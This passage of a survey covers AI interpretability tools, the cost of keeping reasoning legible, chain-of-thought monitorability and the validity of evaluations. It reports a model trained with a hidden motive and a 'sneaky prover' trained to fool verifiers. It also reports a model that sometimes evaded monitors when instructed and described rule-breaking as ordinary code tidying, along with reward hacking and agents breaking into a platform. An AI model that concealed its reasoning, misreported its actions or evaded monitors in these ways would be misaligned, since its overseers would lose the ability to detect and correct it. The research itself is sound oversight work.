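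A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) needs no answers to learn from. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how it works:

1. Record an activation h from the model under study.
2. Give h to a second copy of the model, the verbaliser, which writes a text explanation.
3. Give only that text to a third copy, the reconstructor, which produces an activation ĥ.
4. Train both copies so that ĥ becomes as similar to h as possible.

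Like an NLA, an SAE is an autoencoder that learns by rebuilding activations, but it has to pass the information through a few active features instead of a piece of writing. Researchers therefore reused the central idea of SAEs in a tool whose output anyone can read without training. They gave up a simple mechanism, because both halves of an NLA are full-sized language models.

Anthropic compared NLAs with other tools in an auditing game. It had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, which led to dozens of odd habits such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated auditor won if it found the motive. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. With an NLA, it won between 12% and 15% of the time.

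In earlier versions of the game, auditors had won with other interpretability tools by tracing the odd habits back to the training data. The auditor with an NLA did not have that data, which matters in practice because a real hidden motive might not come from any particular set of documents.

NLA explanations can be false. One listed phrases like "Wearing my white jacket" that were not in the text being explained. A reader can catch that kind of error by checking the text, but an invented thought is much harder to catch because nobody can look up what the model was thinking. False explanations are a lasting concern because training rewards whatever text helps the reconstructor. A false detail might help if it conveyed the right mood or topic, and in principle the two copies could come to use some phrases as a private code.

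Anthropic has used NLAs to estimate how often Claude suspects that it is being tested. The explanations mentioned a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. That contrast is reassuring, because an NLA that produced mentions of testing at random would have done so in real conversations too. But benchmark problems also have a more artificial style than ordinary conversations, and the NLA might be responding to that style whether or not Claude had noticed it.

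The best-supported results come from cases where someone could check the answer another way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English questions in other languages, and NLAs helped researchers find the training data responsible. Anthropic tells NLA users to look for recurring themes rather than trust single statements, and to confirm findings with other methods.

Viswanath, an interpretability researcher, used the two newest tools, NLAs and the J-lens, to check each other. Nanda had written in his review that he was not confident enough in NLAs to treat their explanations as the truth about a model. Viswanath therefore planted known concepts in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using the J-lens to split each concept into a part the lens could express and a part it could not. The model reported the first part but denied noticing the second. An NLA named the second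 part almost every time and gave no false alarms in four kinds of control. This shows that an NLA can recognise a strong, artificial signal that the J-lens misses. Viswanath acknowledges that it is weaker evidence about natural thoughts.

NLAs also require more computation than lenses. Reading an activation with a lens takes a couple of matrix multiplications, while an NLA has to write hundreds of tokens, which rules out running it on every token of a long transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that Anthropic has released its training code and several trained NLAs for open models, so people without access to Claude can study them. Viswanath could use an NLA without knowing how it worked inside. Correcting a particular explanation that an NLA has invented is harder than the task the makers of the R-lens faced, because there is no short calculation in which to look for the error.

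### Training models that are easier to read

All of these tools work on a model that has already been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead tried to train a model that would be easier to read. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every part of the residual stream. Gao's team forced almost all the weights to be zero, so each neuron could connect to only a few others.

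They then gave the model small tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without ruining its performance, and what remained was the *circuit*. The quotation-mark circuit was small enough to describe in a few sentences. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head later copies that information to the end of the string.

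Sparse models needed much smaller circuits than ordinary models that predicted text equally well, but they needed far more computing power to reach the same ability. This loss of efficiency, which comes from making the whole model readable, is much larger than the small losses Rudin found with structured data. Gao's models were tiny by current standards, and nobody has trained a competitive chatbot this way. Gao's team also tried to link sparse models to ordinary ones, so that a circuit in the readable model could help explain the other. If those links work on large models, researchers could use the extra computing power only for the model they study, not for the one people use.

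### Whether networks are readable already

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of this effort had started from a mistake. In 2019, he had helped find the original evidence for superposition with Olah, a circuit in an image model that seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says no later part of the network reads the car feature back out of those neurons, so nothing was hidden there. He knows of no other published example.

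He proposes that a neuron's seemingly unrelated responses usually developed from one another. One neuron in a language model started by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things. He also retrained the old image model with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret before, but 99–100% were afterwards.

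He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He treats the new figures as a rough guide because they depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations people include.

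Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more detailed measurements from the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many specialised "experts". Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using the descriptions, a judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This is a fairly easy test, because the comparison was with random text, which seldom resembles whatever the neuron responds to. Tigges and colleagues agree that some neurons do have unrelated jobs.

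At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by using the J-lens to read what each neuron adds to the output. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both when the text is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An earlier automated description, based on when the neuron fires, does not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also used neurons to examine methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

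The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. The most detailed reply to the essay so far, inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), points out that Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model. It repeats the measurement on 23 open models, finding how many neurons each must keep per token for its error to rise by no more than 2.9%.

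As models grow, they need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. If 2–4% of those 286,000 were as hard to understand as the leftover neurons in Cammarata's estimate, roughly 6,000 to 11,000 neurons would be unexplained for every token. Even if every neuron had a clear one-line description, nobody could read 286,000 lines per token, so researchers would still need a way to summarise how the neurons work together.

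inneratom-ai also questions where the tidiness comes from. In two models with experts, the neurons looked selective mainly because the model had already sorted the tokens before sending them to each expert. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. This may not apply to the model that Goodfire studied, where the sorting depends much less on what the token is.

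Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, the other tools could still be necessary. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but not in the neurons, where overlapping concepts would create too much noise. Lenses read the residual stream, as do many SAEs and probes.

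A dictionary of neurons would have a practical advantage over a dictionary of SAE features, because everyone who downloads the same open model gets the same neurons. One team's labels therefore remain valid for every other team, and anyone can test them. inneratom-ai plans to do this next, with a labelling study of the 90% claim.

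## What it costs to keep a model's reasoning readable

People can read a model's chain of thought without tools for interpreting its internals, but keeping it readable may make the model less accurate. A model that only has to get answers right may find ways of doing so that nobody can follow. Researchers have measured the effect of readability on accuracy, known as the legibility tax, mostly on school mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Their results range from a gain in accuracy to a loss of more than 30 percentage points.

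### Rewarding the steps or the answer

Suppose the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than three times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. If the numerator is x, then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 6x − 14, and x is 14. *Outcome supervision* rewards a model for reaching 14, while *process supervision* rewards it for each correct step. A model that wrote 5x = 6x − 7 and then concluded that x is 14 would receive the full reward under outcome supervision, because its two mistakes cancel out.

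*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared two ways of training a model on grade-school word problems. One version of the model learned from final answers, and another learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. Each version made 96 attempts at every problem. The team then either took the most common answer or used a *reward model*, a network trained to score solutions, to choose one. People also checked solutions with correct final answers for wrong steps.

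| What the model learned from | How the team chose an answer | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Learning from steps made little difference to the final answers but removed a large share of the hidden errors. The figures for hidden errors are noisy. Counting only errors that both readers saw would lower the 12.4% to 2.1%, and counting errors that either saw would raise it to 22.8%. Still, there is no sign here that readable reasoning reduced accuracy, though it required people to write out the solutions.

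Uesato and colleagues also found a way to save some of that labour. They trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores agreed better with human judgements of the steps than with the correctness of the final answers, perhaps because recognising a bad step is easier than predicting a wrong answer. When they trained a model to score well with this reward model, hidden errors fell to 5.5%, although the only human reasoning it had been given was five worked examples.

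On harder problems, process supervision did better on final answers too. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions by an OpenAI model. They trained a reward model on these labels to estimate the probability that each step is right, then multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution. One doubtful step can therefore give a solution a low score: nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.2 score 0.18, while ten steps at 0.95 score 0.60.

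Choosing the top-scoring attempt solved 78.2% of a sample from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. On science and mathematics exams too recent to be in the training data, this method got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% when a reward model trained on final answers chose the attempt and 61.3% when the most common answer was used. The two reward models were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison with identical data, which their best reward model labelled instead of people. Process supervision did better at every amount of data they tried.

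In that work the legibility tax was negative, but the team used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions. Training the model that wrote the solutions to score well would have been a harder test, because a model in training can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### Why DeepSeek gave up step rewards

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried step rewards while developing its reasoning model R1 but dropped them. Its January 2025 paper on R1 gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is right, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labels do not scale. Third, when a trained network judges the steps, the model learns to exploit that network, so the developer has to keep retraining it.

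DeepSeek mainly rewarded correct answers, which simple rules could check. An early version called R1-Zero learned to reason well this way, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. DeepSeek then added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance, a legibility tax that DeepSeek accepted.

Rewarding checkable answers has since become a common way to train reasoning models. Other researchers have looked for cheaper ways to judge steps. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reduces the need for human labels by using language models to check whether each step of a mathematical solution follows from the problem and the steps already accepted. However, the judge is still a trained model that another model might learn to exploit.

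Training pressure can also make a model's written reasoning less informative about what the model is doing, so developers who want to monitor the reasoning have a reason not to grade it. This is nearly the opposite of what supporters of process supervision had hoped for. They liked the method partly because it directly rewards a model for reasoning in ways people endorse.

### Training a model to be easy to check

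In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get grade-school problems right, with no reward for clarity. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. Contractors given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training continued. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

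Their remedy is a game with three roles. A small *verifier* scores how likely a solution is to be right. A *helpful prover* tries to write correct solutions that get high scores, and a *sneaky prover* tries to write incorrect solutions that get high scores. One large model plays both provers, depending on its instructions. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using a mixture of solutions from earlier rounds.
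2. The large model practises both prover roles against that verifier.
3. The team adds the new solutions to the verifier's training data, returns every model to its starting weights and begins again.

The verifier trains on the sneaky prover's tricks, so it should get harder to fool, and the helpful prover should have to write solutions that even a small model can check.

The reward that worked best depends on V′, which is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch:

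- V′ if the score is above average and the solution suits the role (correct for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one)
- −V′ if the score is above average but the solution does not suit the role
- −1 if the score is average or below

With this reward, a helpful prover loses a full point for a correct but unconvincing solution, but only 0.8 for a wrong solution with a V′ of 0.8. Kirchner and colleagues tried a version that put correctness first, but training went less well. The preference for convincing solutions may be one reason the final model was less accurate.

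By the last round, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could judge the original model's, and the helpful prover solved many more problems. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives figures of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correct answers.

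Whether a 20-point loss is too much depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a checker never rejects a right answer and catches 90% of the errors in the legible model's solutions, but only half of those in the other model's. (These catch rates are invented.) Out of 100 problems, the legible model gives 60 right answers and 4 undetected errors, and the other gives 80 right answers and 10 undetected errors. The legible model is the better choice only if an undetected error does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. An undetected error may well be that harmful in medical doses or safety code, but probably not in homework.

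Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small model also made solutions easier for people to check. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to oversee systems more capable than themselves, but the gap between the models can be too large or too small. The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the two were equal, the verifier did not get harder to fool, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The method also needs problems with known answers, because both provers' rewards depend on whether a solution is correct.

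### Writing the proof separately

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models. They trained the solver only to get answers right. The translator then rewrote each solution so that a small verifier could check it, but had to keep the solver's answer. A sneaky version of the translator was given the correct answer and argued for wrong ones.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translator 56.9%, so translation barely reduced accuracy. A model trained on Kim and Lee's version of the original game scored 22.3%. This comparison probably makes the original game look worse than it is, because their version lost nearly 35 points, while Kirchner's team lost 20. Kim and Lee used small, old models, and they suggest that the original game might have done better if the prover could reason before writing its proof. They ran no tests with people, so the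 evidence that the translations are easier to read is that they looked shorter and better organised.

Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it reaches the same answer as the solver, even if it doesn't describe how the solver got there. Similarly, Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if someone can check whether it is right, whatever reasoning produced it. Being able to check a solution is often enough in mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. It is much less useful to someone who wants to know whether an AI agent is hiding something. A translator could write a clear and correct justification for a piece of code without mentioning that the model that wrote the code had been trying to cheat.

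### A readable method that was also strong

Chain-of-thought monitoring is meant to help with that second kind of question, and at first it seemed to have no legibility tax. Language models did better on hard problems when they wrote out their steps, so developers who wanted capable models got readable reasoning as a by-product. OpenAI has said that its monitoring of this text would probably have caught the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, if it had been running.

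*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why developers can monitor a model's written reasoning and why they might lose that ability. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces a token. A longer calculation has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. Models also tend to write this text in ordinary language because they learned from human writing. But more training could make the text drift away from ordinary language, and new designs could let models reason in vectors instead of words. Korbak and colleagues therefore called the opportunity for monitoring fragile. They wanted developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider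 them when deciding how to train and release models.

The working-memory argument is weaker than it looks. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases in which a model needed its written reasoning to do a task, but a monitor could not tell from that reasoning what had influenced the answer. The experiments used harmless behaviours and models with at most 31 billion parameters, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often they would hide something dangerous in a leading model.

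*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes monitoring a model's reasoning as a chain of five conditions. The written reasoning has to exist and be necessary for hard tasks, be in language people can read, and match the computation behind the answer. A monitor then has to catch harmful behaviour by reading the reasoning, and do better than it would by watching the model's actions alone.

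Readability is the easiest of these to test. For instance, a language model calibrated against human ratings can rate the text from 0 to 4. Faithfulness is harder to test. Researchers can plant a hint that changes a model's answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. They can alter part of the reasoning and check whether the answer gets worse, as it should if the model relies on that part. They can also reword the text without changing its apparent meaning. If performance drops, the exact wording probably carried information that an ordinary reader would miss. No single test covers every kind of failure.

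Another way is to test the monitor directly. In evaluations that OpenAI researchers published in 2025, a second model acts as the monitor and answers a question about what the first model did, such as whether a hint affected its answer or whether it cheated on a coding task. The monitor sees the first model's reasoning, its actions, or both. The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases that it passes. Multiplying these shares gives 0 for a monitor that flags everything and 0.25 for one that flips a coin.

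### Models that write less down

OpenAI ran these evaluations on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models. Most of the gap with the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none, and often omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needs.

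Most of the gap closed when the two models wrote similarly large amounts. A developer might therefore recover some monitorability by having a model write more, though this would take more computing time and wouldn't fix everything. In one set of health questions, a planted opinion shifted Astra's answers, but even its long reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. In some coding tasks that required breaking a rule, Sol tended to say that it was getting round the constraint, while Astra often described the same thing as ordinary tidying of the code.

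Astra's actions were easier to interpret than Sol's. In some tests, its final answers disclosed more about what had influenced them. In another, Astra scored better only because it concealed a violation less skilfully, so a higher score does not always mean that a model is more honest.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested how well Astra solves problems without writing out its reasoning. It estimated the model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take on problems that the model can solve 50% of the time. With no written reasoning, Astra's time horizon for competition mathematics was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6 minutes. The Institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate the estimate. Astra also followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning on 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. A model that can shape its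 reasoning on request might also be able to do so for its own purposes.

The Institute had limited time and did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor. OpenAI did, and found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to, though it apparently could not hide long, necessary reasoning inside innocent text. OpenAI was willing to release Astra because it judged the model to be better behaved than Sol overall.

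Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check why monitorability fell, and OpenAI does not fully know. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. It is also quite confident that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over what it writes. That control increased during reinforcement learning and went along with the ability to solve problems without writing. According to press reports that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed, Astra uses a "looped" transformer, which passes information through some of its layers repeatedly, so it can do more reasoning before each word.

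The evidence about other companies' models is less clear. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 had improved at unwritten reasoning. This gives monitors less to read on some tasks, but it does not show that the written reasoning reveals less. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic found that the previous version, Mythos 5.1, had slightly more control over its reasoning than Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's tests for unfaithful reasoning have shown improvement in more powerful models. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, but said its reasoning was still legible and informative.

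### What happens to research that depends on it

Chain-of-thought monitoring relies on text written by the model being monitored, whereas most other legible methods in this debate were designed to be legible. That text was readable because certain kinds of models, trained in certain ways, needed to write a lot down. A developer can change this unintentionally, so a monitor that worked well on one model may have little to read on the next.

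Later research may not be able to build on results that depend on a model's written reasoning. Cooney and colleagues tested their model judge only on lies that showed up in the written reasoning, so a developer could learn little from its score about a model that wrote almost no reasoning. The theorem behind randomised smoothing has lasted better because new networks cannot make it false.

The 2025 evaluations have so far remained useful, though, even as the property they measure has declined. OpenAI could use them on Astra to work out how much of the decline came from shorter reasoning and how much from less informative reasoning. They can also show whether a future model is better or worse.

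The decline also partly supports Leo Gao's case for understanding why methods work. Korbak and colleagues knew why chain-of-thought monitoring worked, so they could say in advance what might make it stop working, and developers knew what to measure. Someone relying on an opaque detector might have learned that it was failing only after it had missed something. But the warning did not prevent the decline, and OpenAI still cannot say exactly which part of Astra's training caused it.

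### Whether developers will keep it

Developers decide how to build their models, so they could choose to keep the reasoning readable, either by rejecting designs that reason without text or by accepting a somewhat weaker model. The reasoning would then be readable by design rather than by accident, and research could rely on it for as long as developers kept that commitment.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra calls preserving chain-of-thought monitorability "a core goal of the research program". In the system card, OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It does not say what the limit is. OpenAI is investigating whether it can reverse the increase in Astra's control over its own reasoning, and admits to "real uncertainty" about whether its efforts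 will succeed.

Anthropic has relied less on this kind of monitoring. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for several training mistakes that put pressure on its models' written reasoning. It adds that preserving monitorability was not one of Anthropic's top priorities, because the claims in the company's risk report do not depend much on it. Redwood Research does not regard the mistakes as typical of Anthropic's safety work, but they suggest that a company can damage monitorability without deciding to give it up.

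Competition makes the choice harder. Models that reason without text could be faster and more capable, so a company that refuses to build them may fall behind one that does. Davies and Bearman think that most leading developers value monitorability but may hesitate to give up speed or capability for it without some assurance that their rivals will do the same. They propose that every developer regularly report on the five conditions and give qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning and to relevant details of the model's design. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already report fully on how much the reasoning helps a monitor, but only partly on the other four conditions.

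Others want developers to make commitments about model design. According to Davies and Bearman, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues have asked developers to report the longest computation each model can do without readable intermediate steps, and to publish a policy on which architectures could reduce monitorability. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan favour preserving transparent designs through developers' promises or possibly regulation. They also want developers to show that any move away from written reasoning does not make a model harder to monitor.

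Published figures alone may not be enough. OpenAI's report on Astra drew criticism from the press and a US senator, but OpenAI had released the model anyway. OpenAI's commitment also concerns monitoring in general, which it says could rely on activations, models trained to confess, or a mixture of methods. It could therefore keep its promise even if its models stopped writing readable reasoning.

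## Whether evaluations can be repeated and built on

OpenAI could measure how far Astra's monitorability had fallen because researchers had published the tests a year earlier and could run them again. Anyone who compares models, laboratories or progress from one year to another relies on being able to rerun evaluations. A team can *repeat* a result by running the original code on the original data, or *reproduce* it by gathering its own evidence and reaching the same conclusion. It can also *extend* the evaluation to new models or questions.

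A result that others can repeat may still be wrong. For example, Cooney and colleagues could repeat the published deception probe's catch rate even though an error in the code had inflated it. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) call a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the analysis is correct, because under a narrower definition that only requires the same code to give the same numbers, a result caused by a bug would count as reproducible.

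### Data leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, studied research that uses machine learning to make predictions, in fields from medicine to law. They looked for *data leakage*, which happens when a model gets information during training that it would not have in real use. In the simplest case, researchers test a model on the data they trained it on. In other cases, the same patient appears in both the training and test sets, or one of the inputs reveals the answer.

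The 2022 survey found errors in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. The 2023 journal version lowered the count to 294 papers, and by May 2024 the running list on the project's Princeton University page had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. In one review of legal research, 156 of 171 papers had problems. These totals are weak evidence of how common leakage is in science as a whole, because the list includes only fields where somebody looked for errors and found them. The counts also depend on which papers the compilers include. The 2022 table listed all 62 papers from a review of radiology research, but the later list has only 16 of them.

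Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that predict civil wars. Four papers had reported that complex models such as random forests did better than logistic regression. Three of them either filled in missing values using the training and test data together or used a dataset prepared that way. The fourth used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models did not do substantively better in any of the four. In this field, the apparent loss of accuracy from choosing a readable model was due to the errors.

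Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers alone. Kapoor and Narayanan needed the code, the data and the meaning of each variable, but they did not need to know what a random forest had learned. Errors can last a long time without this kind of checking. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited more than 600 times before anyone discovered leakage in it.

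Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" with precise arguments that leakage has not occurred. Outsiders can check the sheet only if they can also run the code. Kapoor and Narayanan's survey did not cover tests of language models, but leakage also occurs in those tests when the questions end up in the text that a model trains on.

### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

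A benchmark can measure the wrong thing even if it is free of leakage, easy to read and easy to run. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a popular test of mathematical reasoning. Students take it without calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain *construct validity*, which is how well a test supports claims about what it is supposed to measure.

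Bean's team had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Benchmarks for alignment often had this problem, because people disagree about what a word like "harmlessness" covers. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so readers of the other 84% cannot easily tell whether a difference between models is real or due to chance.

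Two reviewers independently read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages are therefore approximate, but disagreement between reviewers is unlikely to account for so many missing statistics.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether benchmarks for safety measure anything beyond how capable a model is. If they don't, a company can train a larger model, watch its safety scores rise and report progress on safety. Ren's team used the following method:

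1. Collect the scores of many models on ordinary capability benchmarks, such as school mathematics and common-sense questions. Rescale each benchmark so that its scores have the same average and spread.
2. Find the weighted sum of these scores that varies most from model to model. This is the first principal component, and each model's value on it is its capabilities score.
3. Rank the models by capabilities score and by their score on a safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer.
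4. Calculate the correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if they are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

Across 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, the single capabilities score accounted for 70.8% of the variation. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a correlation that high is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 40% low.

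| Benchmark | What people use it to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Oversight of models that know more than their overseers | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Lack of bias in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −31.4% |
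| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. More capable models did worse on a few of the benchmarks. For instance, they were more inclined to repeat a user's opinion and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

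One of the failures came from an easy-to-read formula, the Brier score. It is a common measure of calibration, meaning whether a model is right as often as its stated confidence implies. The score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose one model always says it is 95% sure and is right 95% of the time, and another always says 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, and 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the more accurate model seems much better calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that keeps only the calibration part of the score.

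Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would easily pass their test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out a fuller standard from psychology, in which tests of the same property should agree with one another and be distinguishable from tests of other properties. Ren and colleagues checked only the second requirement. Two honesty benchmarks could be unrelated both to capability and to each other, in which case at least one would not be measuring honesty.

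A high correlation may also arise because developers do more safety training on their largest models, or because capability really improves the safety property. In the second case, Ren and colleagues advise researchers to work on something else, since the problem will shrink as models grow. That advice is risky because the correlations can change. One set of difficult photographs seemed to test something distinct in early image classifiers, but later classifiers' scores on them had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy.

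Researchers can avoid much of the problem by comparing two safety methods on the same model, because its capability is then roughly constant. Ren and colleagues reply that people tend to ignore such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. For example, one bias benchmark included unambiguous questions only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported results on the unambiguous ones as a safety metric.

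### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, created one of the most widely used measures of AI progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. The measure is popular partly because of its unit. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a team of forecasters who call the benchmark the best one available for predicting very capable AI.

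To calculate a time horizon, METR pays skilled people to do software tasks under timed conditions and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then has an AI agent try each task several times and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the chance that the agent succeeds at a task of length t:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

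Each agent has its own fitted values of h and β. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to the fit for Claude Opus 4.6. The 80% horizon is then 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1 hour 11 minutes, so the tasks this agent can do reliably are much shorter than 12 hours.

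Results also vary a lot around the average. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that the human times are for people new to the project, and that an 8-hour horizon does not mean an AI system can do a day of an experienced employee's job.

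### What other people did with it

METR publishes its analysis code and much of its data, so outsiders can rework the measure. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that a task gets harder for AI systems by the same amount each time the time it takes humans doubles, and instead fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 systems on 228 tasks. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks of those lengths were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results better.

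Another outsider examined the human times, which METR treats as exact although it had to estimate some of them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analysis was done. The horizons themselves changed more, rising by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts.

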